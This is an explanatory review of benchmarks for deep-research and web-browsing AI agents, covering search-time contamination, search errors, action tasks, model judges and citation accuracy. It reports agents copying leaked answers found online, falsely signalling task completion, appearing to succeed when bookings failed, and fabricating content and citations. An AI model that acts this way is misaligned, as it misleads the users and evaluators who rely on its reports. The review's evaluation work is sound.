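An agent can find a test's questions or answers on the web while taking the test, which is called search-time contamination. To prevent this, OpenAI blocked some websites when it ran GAIA, and Anthropic did the same for Humanity's Last Exam. Unlike ordinary contamination, in which a test gets into a model's training data, search-time contamination can affect even a model that finished training before the test existed.

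Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such contamination in six sets of medical questions. They worked mainly with Tongyi's open agent, because they could read its full trajectories. In one run, the agent was reasoning through a clinical case when it opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contained the question and its answer. The agent dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

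Their software looks for three kinds of leak. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include addresses linked to tests, such as a dataset page on Hugging Face or a set of flashcards on Quizlet. The software detects these by matching patterns in the addresses. In question-context leakage, a page contains the question's wording but not its answer. Here the software finds the longest stretch of text that the question q shares with the page d, and divides its length by the length of the question:

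overlap = LCS(q, d) / |q|

In explicit answer leakage, the page also reveals the answer. Wang and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to detect this. On one of the six sets, they compared its labels with human labels and found that it caught 83.3% of the leaked answers, with no false positives.

Leaks turned up in every set. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a leaked answer for almost a quarter of the questions. The effect on scores is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues didn't block the leaks and run the same questions again. They compared questions on which a leak occurred with questions on which none did:

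| Tongyi's agent | Search off | Search on, all questions | Search on, no test-related addresses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |

Wang and colleagues' headline figure, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, matches the four-point drop on Humanity's Last Exam, but it rests on very few questions. The agent got 16 of 77 right when no test-related web address appeared and 21 of 72 when one did, a difference that could easily arise by chance. On MedMCQA and MedQA, the agent scores higher when the questions where such an address appeared are removed. One likely reason is that an agent searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more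 chances to come across these addresses. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are about equally difficult, but the MedMCQA and MedQA results suggest otherwise.

The evidence is much clearer for leaked answers alone. On MedQA, only 8% of the agent's provisional answers were right just before it found a leaked answer, against 90% just after. (The first figure counts a turn with no provisional answer as wrong.) Wang and colleagues also used a Cox model, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients survive. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer:

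h(t) = h_0(t) · exp(β_1x_1(t) + β_2x_2(t) + β_3x_3(t))

The function h(t) is the chance of reaching the correct answer at turn t if the agent hasn't reached it before, and h_0(t) is that chance when nothing has leaked. Each x switches from 0 to 1 once its kind of leak has occurred, and exp(β) is the factor by which that leak multiplies the chance. The factor for leaked answers was 4.2 on MedQA and ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six sets, but the highest value comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the software detected only five leaks of this kind. Test-related addresses alone didn't help the agent, and on most of the sets they were associated with a lower chance of success.

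An agent can also find many leaked answers and gain little from them. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added about two points at most. Step's agent had a leak rate of 9% and scored 93% with search and 92% without. Leaks can raise a score a lot only when the model can't answer many of the questions on its own, as is the case for most models on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. Wang and colleagues tested only medical questions, and exam questions are unusually easy to find online, so these leak rates may not apply to other subjects.

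### Blocklists, secret questions and frozen webs

A blocklist is easy to set up, but it only covers sites that someone has thought of. Exam questions spread to forums, flashcards and homework sites, and Wang and colleagues admit that their list of addresses probably misses some of them. A broad list can also block useful material. If an evaluator blocks all of GitHub, the agent loses access to legitimate data and documentation there.

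Keeping the questions private prevents copying but also keeps outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Researchers could find the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench only because they could read them. An evaluator who keeps a test secret might never learn of such mistakes. The secrecy is also imperfect, because an agent that searches the live web sends parts of the questions to a search company.

A frozen copy of the web gives every agent the same pages and lets evaluators remove the leaks beforehand. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, does this with a fixed collection of documents that people have checked. But it doesn't test how well an agent copes with blocked pages or breaking news. Restricting the sources alone doesn't reliably prevent leaks. Valyu's agent, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, but its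 leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test written from PubMed articles.

Tests on the live web have the opposite problem, because the right answers change. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that tried 100 public tasks on live sites. For 13 of them, the answer key was out of date or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. At its best, the agent solved about 55 tasks, or about 77% of those it had a fair chance to solve. The paper recommends storing a dated screenshot with each answer, so evaluators can see what the site showed when they wrote the key.

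Wang and colleagues also want companies to publish full trajectories. Commercial products usually show only a summary and a list of web addresses, so an outsider can't tell whether the agent worked out an answer or copied it.

### Where searches go wrong

To find out why agents fail, Yu and colleagues examined whole trajectories from two models, GPT-5-mini and the open model MiroThinker-30B. They gave the models a search tool and a page-reading tool and ran them on 403 tasks from GAIA, BrowseComp, a Chinese version of BrowseComp, and XBench-DS, another Chinese search test. GPT-5 acted as judge. Both models were well behind the best of late 2026, so the kinds of error they made are more informative than how often they made them.

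Of MiroThinker's 19,574 steps, 37% contained an error. Less than 1% of these errors were malformed tool calls. The most common error, at 36%, was using a tool for something it can't do. In one example, the model entered the address of a page about naval history into the search engine instead of opening the page. Another 28% of errors came from searching in the wrong place, such as looking for a scientific preprint on Wikipedia, and 16% came from websites that block automated visitors.

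MiroThinker got more answers right on the benchmark where more of its steps had errors. On GAIA, 72% of its steps had errors and it got 63% of the answers right. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps had errors, but it got 17% of the answers right. An agent that picks the wrong tool usually gets an error message and tries again, whereas a bad search strategy produces no warning.

The two models failed in different ways over whole tasks. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 174 of the 403 tasks. MiroThinker kept going but wrote ineffective queries on 79 tasks, and on 50 it overlooked evidence it had already retrieved. In one failed run, an agent looking for a music video tried bands with "Saint" in their names, then videos about a mother's grief, then national tragedies, and never opened a page that could have confirmed any of them.

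Yu and colleagues report that models with fewer flawed runs also got more answers right. The judging method accounts for part of this correlation, because the judge saw the correct answer and was told to check whether the agent had found it. Some flawed runs still produced correct answers. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini answered 41 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 of its runs free of error, so at least 22 correct answers came from flawed searches. Most of those searches had probably stopped too soon.

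Two report-writing systems were also tested on 100 open-ended tasks. Open Deep Research, using GPT-5, drifted from the user's request in 51 reports and included unsupported material in 25. Step's system drifted in 7 but included unsupported material in 80. The systems used different models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model or the harness caused the differences.

### What a search score is good evidence for

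A score above 90% on BrowseComp is strong evidence that a system can find an obscure fact when the fact is online and the question identifies it precisely. Contamination may explain a few points of that score, but hardly the rise from 51.5%. The official could reasonably ask such a system how many electric buses Oslo had in 2023, then open the cited page to confirm the number.

The BrowseComp score is much weaker evidence about questions that have no published answer, because every question in the test has one. If no one has recorded how a certain bus performs at −10 °C, for example, a high score doesn't guarantee that the system would report that the data is missing.

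Success at finding single facts does not fully carry over to writing a report, because small error rates add up across many facts and the agent has to decide which facts to look for.

### Tasks that end in an action

People often use Manus to do things on websites, such as making a booking or completing a form. To grade these tasks properly, an evaluator has to check what happened on the site, because the agent's own confirmation is weak evidence that it succeeded.

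Some popular tests don't check whether the agent actually completed the task. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 well-known websites, and a language model grades the runs from screenshots. The top score on Steel.dev's list is 99.19%. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a frozen version of the test, which uses stored sites and also checks the site's database. Five sets of published scores for small open models were 12.8 to 33.1 percentage points higher than the same models' results on the frozen version. In some runs, the agent appeared to have succeeded although the shopping cart was empty or the booking had never gone through. Using stored sites instead of live ones may explain part of the gap in scores.

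*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, including purchases, appointments and job applications. For each task, a person first completed it and identified the message that would finalise it. When an agent sent that message, software recorded its contents and blocked it, so no shop received a false order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate at 33.3%, GPT-5.4 solved 6.5% of the tasks, and 68 tasks were not solved by any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also served as the judge, which could have biased the scoring in its favour, but human reviewers gave it a slightly higher score of 34.6%.

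For six of the eight models, many failures happened because the agent reached the final confirmation but didn't submit it. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the user had asked the agent to complete the whole task. Many users would prefer an agent that stops and asks before spending their money, so a low score partly reflects caution. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the results probably don't reflect the best current agents.

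*AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey by the web-data company Decodo that gives agents credit for that kind of pause. Decodo scored 45 agents from 0 to 2 on each of ten functions, based first on the vendors' documents and then on tests of selected claims. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act came first with 18 points out of 20. Transactions had the lowest average, 0.43 out of 2, because agents often reached the checkout but didn't complete the purchase. Of the 35 tools whose documents described multi-step tasks, 51% documented no confirmation before irreversible actions.

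A vendor can earn some of these points by writing clear documentation, so they aren't success rates. In the headline of TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, "despite claiming they ..." refers to the vendors' descriptions of their products, not to agents falsely reporting finished work.

*WebPageBench* (2026) measures false reports of success by comparing an agent's signal that it has finished with the events recorded on the page. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, run in the open-source harness OpenManus, signalled completion on every task, but the recorded events confirmed only 59%, so the signal was no help in identifying the other 41%. A Gemini model in another harness, OpenHands, completed 57.2% of the tasks but signalled completion on only 46.1%, and nearly all of those signals were correct. A user of the second agent could trust its reports of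 success but would redo some finished work.

The newest results come from ShellBench, a test of everyday chores launched in November 2026. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes 100 tasks modelled on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. Each task comes with a realistic clutter of emails, receipts and outdated records, and some include planted malicious instructions. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 62.5%. But when it attempted the same task three times, it succeeded on all three less than half the time, according to *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成* (林, 2026). The models tested proposed a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of their attempts to pay bills. Astra had found the answer to 91.5% of BrowseComp's questions, so an excellent search score is a poor reason to trust an agent with everyday chores.

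## How good are the reports, and who judges them?

Software can grade an answer to how many electric buses Oslo has, but not a report on whether a town should buy forty of them. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider it "almost impossible" to establish a standard answer to a complex research question.

Without an answer key, evaluators can compare a report with a reference report on the same question, check it against an expert's rubric, or ask a grader which of two reports is better. The grader is sometimes a person but usually a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output.

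### Comparison with a reference report

Du and colleagues compare reports with a reference by a method they call RACE. Their test has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. RACE grades each report on comprehensiveness, insight, how well it follows instructions, and readability. These dimensions matter more for some tasks than for others, so the judge proposes a weight for each dimension d. It does this T times per task, and software averages the results:

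W_d = (1/T) Σ_j w_d^(j)

The judge then writes criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1. For the official's question, the criteria under comprehensiveness might be the cost of chargers (0.6) and the current grants (0.4). Next the judge reads the report alongside the reference and scores both on every criterion. Software combines the scores into a weighted total S for each report and calculates

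final score = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

Suppose the judge marks out of 10 and gives the bus report 9 for chargers and 6.5 for grants. Its comprehensiveness score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 8. With invented scores for the other dimensions, the totals might be:

| | Weight | Bus report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Following instructions | 0.20 | 9 | 9 |
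| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 7.5 | 8.2 |

The final score is 7.5/(7.5 + 8.2), or 47.8 on a 100-point scale. A report as good as the reference gets 50, and one with half the reference's total gets 33.3, so 47.8 means that the report was rated slightly below the reference, not that 47.8% of it is right. Du and colleagues use a reference because judges that see one report at a time tend to give everything high marks.

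The RACE judge compares two texts and doesn't open the pages they cite. A separate measure, FACT, checks the citations. In the invented bus report, the 240 km range applied only to buses with diesel heaters. The RACE judge would probably detect this limit only if the reference report happened to give the lower figure for electric heaters.

Gemini Deep Research came first with 48.9, followed by OpenAI's system with 47.0, Perplexity's with 42.3 and Grok's with 40.2. But Gemini Deep Research had also written the reference reports, and another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the judge. We would expect a system compared with its own earlier work to score near 50. Du and colleagues also tried judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed with human graders almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This is somewhat reassuring about the judge, but it doesn't show whether reports score higher for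 resembling Gemini's.

Those reference reports date from April 2025. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a September 2026 run of RACE that still used them, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. A score above 50 now means only that the judge rated a report higher than one from seventeen months earlier.

### Perplexity's rubrics and Perplexity's product

Experts can use a rubric to decide in advance which facts a good report must contain. Staff at the AI search company Perplexity did this for *DRACO* (2026), a test with 100 tasks in ten fields, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. Each task has about 39 criteria, roughly half of them about facts. Gemini 3 Pro acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met or not met. Software then calculates a weighted score as in DR Tulu's training, except that the score can't fall below zero. A report can lose 500 points for dangerous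 medical advice, while a correct fact earns at most 20.

Perplexity's own product came first in all ten fields. It scored 70.5% overall running on Claude Opus 4.6 and 67.2% on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 with ordinary search and code tools scored 59.8%, Gemini Deep Research 59.0% and OpenAI's o3-based system 52.1%.

Perplexity has an obvious conflict of interest, since it chose the tasks and the judge and helped design the rubrics. But the paper reports several safeguards, two of which work against Perplexity. The tasks come from requests after which Perplexity's users gave a thumbs-down or expressed dissatisfaction, so they lean towards its product's weaknesses. If the product scored above 90% on a task, an expert had to revise the rubric, which happened with about 45% of tasks. Twenty-six outside specialists, including doctors and lawyers, worked on the rubrics. Perplexity also published the tasks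 and rubrics, and repeated the grading with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The comparison may still favor Perplexity's product. Perplexity had found that its product did better when users gave more context, and its software rewrote the tasks to add such context. Perplexity tested its current product against OpenAI models from June 2025. Anthropic doesn't offer its research mode to developers, so Perplexity used standard Claude models instead. It chose Gemini 3 Pro as the main judge after an internal comparison with human graders, but the paper doesn't give the results.

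The safeguards make crude favouritism unlikely, but buyers can't rely on the size of Perplexity's lead until an outside evaluator repeats the test. Every system tested scored higher on presentation than on factual accuracy, and this result is less open to suspicion because it applies to all of them. Perplexity's best version scored 90.3% for presentation and 67.9% for factual accuracy.

### Everyday and professional questions

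Tencent's *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) is larger and tests newer models. It has 203 tasks in Chinese and English on subjects such as competitors, financial markets, government data and everyday facts. Annotators spent more than 4,500 hours on the test and wrote 4,014 criteria, about 40% of which name a specific number, event or document. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether a report meets each criterion, and the report's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

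GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 63.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 56.1%. The other ten models scored below 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks. Tencent also has an interest in the results, because it entered two of its own models, which came third and tenth.

All twelve models ran in the same harness, so the scores measure the models rather than the products that companies have built around them. Some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, occasionally asked a question before starting. The harness had nobody to answer it, so those runs failed without producing a report. Users might not mind being asked, and OpenAI's own product deliberately begins with questions.

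Other failures would matter in any setting. Some agents used current data when the user had asked about an earlier period, and fluent summaries left out figures, dates or sources that the user had requested. LifeSearch can detect these omissions because annotators listed the requirements beforehand, but it doesn't lower a report's score for a false claim that no criterion covers.

### Consulting tasks with traps

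In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (May 2026), Asthana, Saksena and Sahu gave 70 consulting tasks to OpenAI's o3-based system, Google's research agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. Each task came with two to four files, such as spreadsheets and PDFs. The source material contained deliberate traps, and people graded the work.

In one task, the agent has to compare a call centre with the best in its industry. The centre averages 6.8 minutes per call, and a presentation gives 5.5 minutes for top performers. According to a footnote in another document, this figure excludes training, coaching and complex calls, and the true one is 6.2 minutes. An agent that misses the footnote reports a gap of 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6. In another task, a maker of car parts wants 10% of the European market. According to a note in a spreadsheet, the company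 can only export, which makes that target unreachable. An agent that overlooks the note may assume the company can open a factory and recommend going ahead.

Each task has about 15 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the final number is right. Former consultants from large firms also graded each response from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analysis, relevance, execution and format. If V is the percentage of checks passed and r̄ the average grade, the combined score is

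½ · V + ½ · (r̄ / 3) · 100

but a zero on any of the five grades reduces the whole score to zero. To count as acceptable, a response has to pass at least 80% of the checks, average at least 2.5 and have no zeros. A response with V = 80 and r̄ = 2.4 scores 80 out of 100 and still isn't acceptable.

OpenAI's system produced acceptable work on 11 of the 70 tasks, and Google's and Anthropic's on 9 each. All three failed on 45 tasks. The graders gave Anthropic's Claude a zero for data integrity on 22 tasks, which means its response contained invented or seriously wrong data.

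These results are the least favorable of any 2026 study discussed here, partly because the standard is so strict. A draft that fails it might still save a consultant several hours. One expert graded each response and another reviewed the grades, so we don't know how often two experts grading independently would agree. Asthana and colleagues plan to measure this in a later version.

### A fixed library with misleading pages

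Traps also occur naturally on the web, where outdated and one-sided pages sit next to good ones. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this mix by giving each of its 100 tasks a fixed library of web pages. Some pages contain the evidence the agent needs, some look relevant but are outdated, biased or wrong, and the rest are noise. Xie and colleagues chose the evidence before writing each question, so they know that the library contains an answer and which pages supply it. They discarded 180 of their 280 candidate tasks, many because the task had more than one plausible interpretation or solution.

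Eight models ran in the same harness, with GPT-5.1 as the main judge. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall. Its reports included 55.3% of the key findings from the web pages when the library held 64,000 tokens, but only 41.8% when it held 512,000. The share of its claims supported by its sources fell much less, from 87.0% to 82.1%. The extra pages mainly made the reports less complete, which readers would find hard to notice.

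Some models followed most of their instructions but made many claims that their sources didn't support. With the largest library, GPT-4.1 followed 82.7% of the instructions, but its sources supported only 58.8% of its claims. For the open model Qwen3-235B, the figures were 80.2% and 49.8%. Both models are old, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

A fixed library could be easier or harder to search than the real web. Xie and colleagues checked this with two models on some of the English tasks and found that searching the live web instead changed the total scores by less than one point. Like BrowseComp, the test can't measure whether an agent would admit that no answer exists.

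### What goes wrong in the reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO's AI Agent Team, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 categories. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts then helped refine them. The table gives each category's share of all the failures.

| Stage | Share | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | shallow analysis 11.1%, misunderstanding the request 10.6%, rigid planning 5.6%, narrow scope 0.9% |
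| Retrieval | 33.1% | gathering too little information 16.3%, not cross-checking 8.7%, failing to integrate sources 2.9%, misrepresenting information 2.9%, mishandling information 2.3% |
| Writing | 38.8% | fabrication 19.0%, departing from the required content or format 10.7%, lack of rigour 4.3%, padding 2.5%, poor structure 2.3% |

The largest category, fabrication, covers terms, methods or references that sound professional but have no factual basis. The team calls it "strategic content fabrication", which implies an intention that nobody could establish from a report. Fabrication tended to occur when agents gathered too little information, as one would expect if they fill gaps in their research from their training. The table gives shares of failures, so it doesn't show what proportion of reports contained a fabrication.

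Although the 2026 studies used different tasks and graders, they support the general pattern. The systems usually understand the request and produce something that looks like a proper report, but they have more trouble finding everything that matters and getting the details right. The consultants, for example, rated 75.7% of responses good or better (at least 2 out of 3) for relevance, but only 42.9% for carrying out calculations and other operations correctly. Readers can't easily spot omissions or errors in a polished text.

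### How far can we trust a model judge?

These results depend mainly on language models as graders, except for the consulting test. Du and colleagues tested their judge, RACE, on 200 reports about 50 Chinese tasks, with three experts grading each report. RACE ranked pairs of reports on the same task the same way as the experts 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. Asking a language model for a score without RACE's criteria or reference report matched the experts on 58.9% of pairs.

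Judges do much better on averages over many reports. RACE's average scores for the four systems correlated at 0.995 with the experts' averages. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four systems, and the simple request also reached 0.989. In LifeSearch, the judge and human graders ranked seven systems similarly (a rank correlation of 0.89) and put the same four on top in the same order. The judge placed Tencent's Hy3 fifth, while the human graders placed it last.

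Wang and colleagues compared eleven judge set-ups with experts' decisions on 402 individual criteria. The best set-up, which they then used for LifeSearch, agreed with the experts 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with them 76% to 79% of the time, depending on its settings. Gemini 3.5 Flash without extra reasoning gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99% of the criteria, but only 76% of its verdicts matched the experts'. The margins of ±0.2 to ±0.4 points in DRACO's results come from repeated grading by one judge, so they also reflect the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy.

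Raw agreement also looks better than it is, because two graders who pass most criteria will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. For *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from OpenAI, Google and Grok on 931 criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of their verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53. They disagreed most often on criteria about critical analysis (27.9% of them). *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judge models on several benchmarks, found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model.

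Some tests avoid scores by asking a judge which of two reports is better. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes one such test, DeepConsult, which pairs each new report on a business question with a baseline report. The order of the two reports can affect the judge's choice, so *ReportLogic* (2026) gives a judge credit only if it picks the same report as the human graders in both orders. When general-purpose models judged the logical quality of deep-research reports, they succeeded on 45% to 69% of pairs. Random guessing would succeed on 25%, so the judges had some skill, but newer models weren't reliably better than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% and Gemini 3 Pro got 54.9%.

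### Long reports and machine prose

A judge might also favour long reports. In LifeSearch, longer reports tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but this could be because they have room to meet more criteria. ByteDance's Doubao wrote longer reports than Tencent's Hy4 Preview (about 12,100 characters against 10,000) but scored lower (43.1% against 49.7%). Studies from 2023 had found a large preference for length, but *Reliability without Validity* found almost none in any of its 21 judges, so length bias seems to be a much smaller problem than it was.

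A preference for the style of AI writing may be a more serious problem. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems and ranked the human drafts first. A judge based on the model Qwen reversed the ranking, giving the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. In chess, where Elo ratings come from, a player rated that far below an opponent would almost never win. The same judge was moderately good at telling whether a review covered the expected papers, but poor at telling sound analysis from plausible mistakes. This was only one judge, and nobody had calibrated it against human grades, so other judges may be less biased. But evaluators who use a model to compare AI reports with human ones need people to check the result.

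### The defence of model judges

There are strong practical reasons to use models as judges. DRACO's main judge graded seven systems on 3,934 criteria in each of five rounds, making nearly 138,000 decisions. A person taking a minute per decision would need about 2,300 hours. Du and colleagues paid about $0.13 for each use of their judge, but needed more than 70 annotators to grade a small part of their test by hand.

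Defenders also point out that human experts disagree with each other. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 58% of the time on average. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The sample is very small, so the judge's true rate of agreement with individuals could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

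*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Five annotators looked at a RACE judge's scores and explanations for 254 criteria and found 97.5% of them reasonable. This is an easier test than independent grading, because the annotators saw the judge's reasoning before giving their opinion and may have accepted scores they wouldn't have given themselves.

Disagreement among human graders weakens the case against model judges, but the two kinds of grader aren't equivalent. If experts' mistakes are mostly unrelated, averaging several experts' scores removes many of them. A model judge that gives higher scores to a certain style will do so in every report, and repeating the grading won't correct this. Noisy human grades are also a poor standard for choosing a model judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests judges against Du and colleagues'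 expert scores, although those experts had agreed on only about two thirds of comparisons.

The best judge also varies between studies. Du and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that a Gemini model agreed most closely with their experts. For *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), eight finance specialists graded reports on eight companies, and GPT-5 matched their grades more closely than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. *Reliability without Validity* reports that a judge's rank could change by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Evaluators therefore need to compare a judge's grades with human grades on the kind of report they plan to evaluate.

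### Why the rankings conflict

Changing the judge usually changes the scores more than the ranking. In *Autorubric*, one judge gave OpenAI's reports 62.0% and the other 77.1%, but both scored Gemini's higher. Xie and colleagues had three other judges grade six models and got nearly the same order as with GPT-5.1. They attribute the small differences to judges favouring models from their own family.

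DRACO claims that the order of systems is stable across its three judges. All three put Perplexity's product first, but the paper's figures show that two of them disagreed on the order of OpenAI's o3-based system and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored the OpenAI system 5.4 points higher than Opus 4.5, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored it 9.3 points lower. Perplexity's lead over plain Opus 4.6, the model inside its product, also shrank from 10.7 points with Gemini as judge to 5.4 with Sonnet 4.5.

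Changing the test can have a much larger effect. DRACO and the consulting study both tested Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o3-based system, and came to opposite conclusions. (They used different versions of Google's agent.)

| | OpenAI (o3) | Google | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DRACO*, main judge | 52.1% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| Consulting, combined score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Consulting, without the zero rule | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
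| Consulting, acceptable responses | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The rule that one zero cancels the whole score explains about half of Claude's deficit in the consulting test. Unread files probably explain some of the rest. Graders' comments suggest that Claude failed to read the supplied files on 27 tasks, compared with 3 for OpenAI's system, and DRACO's tasks had no files. The consulting test also used human graders and included traps that made agents lose points if they copied a number without reading the footnote. No one has run the same reports through both grading methods, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

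Even within the consulting test, the best system depends on the measure. OpenAI's had the highest average score, but Google's produced the best response on slightly more tasks and most often passed every check. Google's also failed completely more often than OpenAI's. The three systems' shares of acceptable responses are too close to rank them.

The OPPO team found a similar conflict when it graded the same systems on RACE and on a checklist of 419 requirements. Tongyi's agent had the lowest RACE score, 30.1, but met 67.5% of the checklist, the second-highest share. Gemini had the highest RACE score but met 63.0%. A report can meet every requirement and still score poorly against a longer, more analytical reference. An official who needs eight specific figures for a council paper would care more about the checklist, while one who needs an argument for or against electric buses would care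 more about the analysis.

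## Do the citations support the claims, and are the sources sound?

Since RACE and most rubric-based judges don't open the pages a report cites, the citations need a test of their own.

A claim's sourcing can fail in five ways. The agent can cite a page that never existed, which has happened even in published consultancy reports. It can cite a page that has since gone offline. The page can be online but not support the claim, for instance if it is cited for the amount of a bus grant but gives no amount. The claim can have no citation at all. Or the page can support the claim but be wrong, for instance if it is a brochure that exaggerates a bus's range.

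### Citation accuracy and citation coverage

Suppose the official's report makes ten claims that need a source, with at most one citation each, and the official checks them all:

| Claims | What the official finds |
|---|---|
| 4 | a sound page that supports the claim |
| 1 | a brochure that supports the claim but exaggerates |
| 1 | a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim |
| 1 | a dead link to a page that once existed |
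| 1 | an address that never existed |
| 2 | no citation |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation coverage is the share of claims that have a citation.

accuracy = 5/8 = 62.5%

coverage = 8/10 = 80%

An agent can raise either number in ways that lower the other. If it deleted its three bad citations, accuracy would rise to 100% and coverage would fall to 50%, although the report would make the same claims. If it instead added unrelated links to the two uncited claims, coverage would rise to 100% and accuracy would fall to 50%. Citation recall avoids this problem because it measures the share of all claims that are supported by their citations, which is five out of ten in every version. None of these measures detects the brochure's exaggeration.

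*ReportBench* (2025) measured how many statements in reports on academic subjects had citations, and how often the cited sources matched the statements. OpenAI's reports averaged 88 statements with a citation and 39 without, so about 69% were cited, and the sources matched 79% of the cited statements. For Gemini Deep Research, about 66% of statements were cited, and the sources matched 73% of those. Language models with web access judged 96% of OpenAI's uncited statements and 92% of Gemini's to be correct. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, but readers have to find the supporting evidence themselves.

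### How software checks a citation

An automatic check splits the report into claims, fetches the cited pages, and has a language model judge whether each page supports its claim. Each step can distort the result.

Splitting is difficult because writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. This matches how models usually cite, but if the source covers only the last sentence, the others count as unsupported.

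Evaluators often can't fetch the cited pages. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download 396,670 cited pages and retrieved 58% of them. An evaluator then has to decide whether to count an unreachable page as a failure or exclude it from the calculation. Excluding the two unreachable pages in the example would raise accuracy from 62.5% to 83%.

The results also depend on how strict the judge is. Onweller and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the cited page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain. Claims that combine sources are also hard to check. If the official's report gives the price difference between an electric bus and a diesel one, and cites a separate page for each price, neither page supports the claim alone. *A Tale of Two Graphs* points out that checking citations one at a time may wrongly mark both as failures.

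### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separated invented web addresses from dead ones. They looked up each address that didn't work in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

In reports from 2025, 3.5% of the addresses OpenAI's Deep Research cited were hallucinated by this definition, and 6.6% were stale. For Gemini Deep Research, the figures were 13.3% and 5.2%. Gemini cited about 113 addresses per report, so about 15 of them would have had no trace of ever existing. Some of those pages may have been real, because the archive is incomplete. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's system may have cited only pages it had visited, but they couldn't confirm this from outside.

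### Two audits from 2025

In FACT, the citation check that Du and colleagues made for DeepResearch Bench, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash lists each statement with the address it cites and removes repeats of the same fact from the same page. It then judges whether the page supports the statement. If N_u,t is the number of statement-address pairs in the report on task t, and N_s,t the number with support, the two scores over all tasks T, as *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* writes them out, are

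citation accuracy = (1/|T|) Σ_t N_s,t / N_u,t

effective citations = (1/|T|) Σ_t N_s,t

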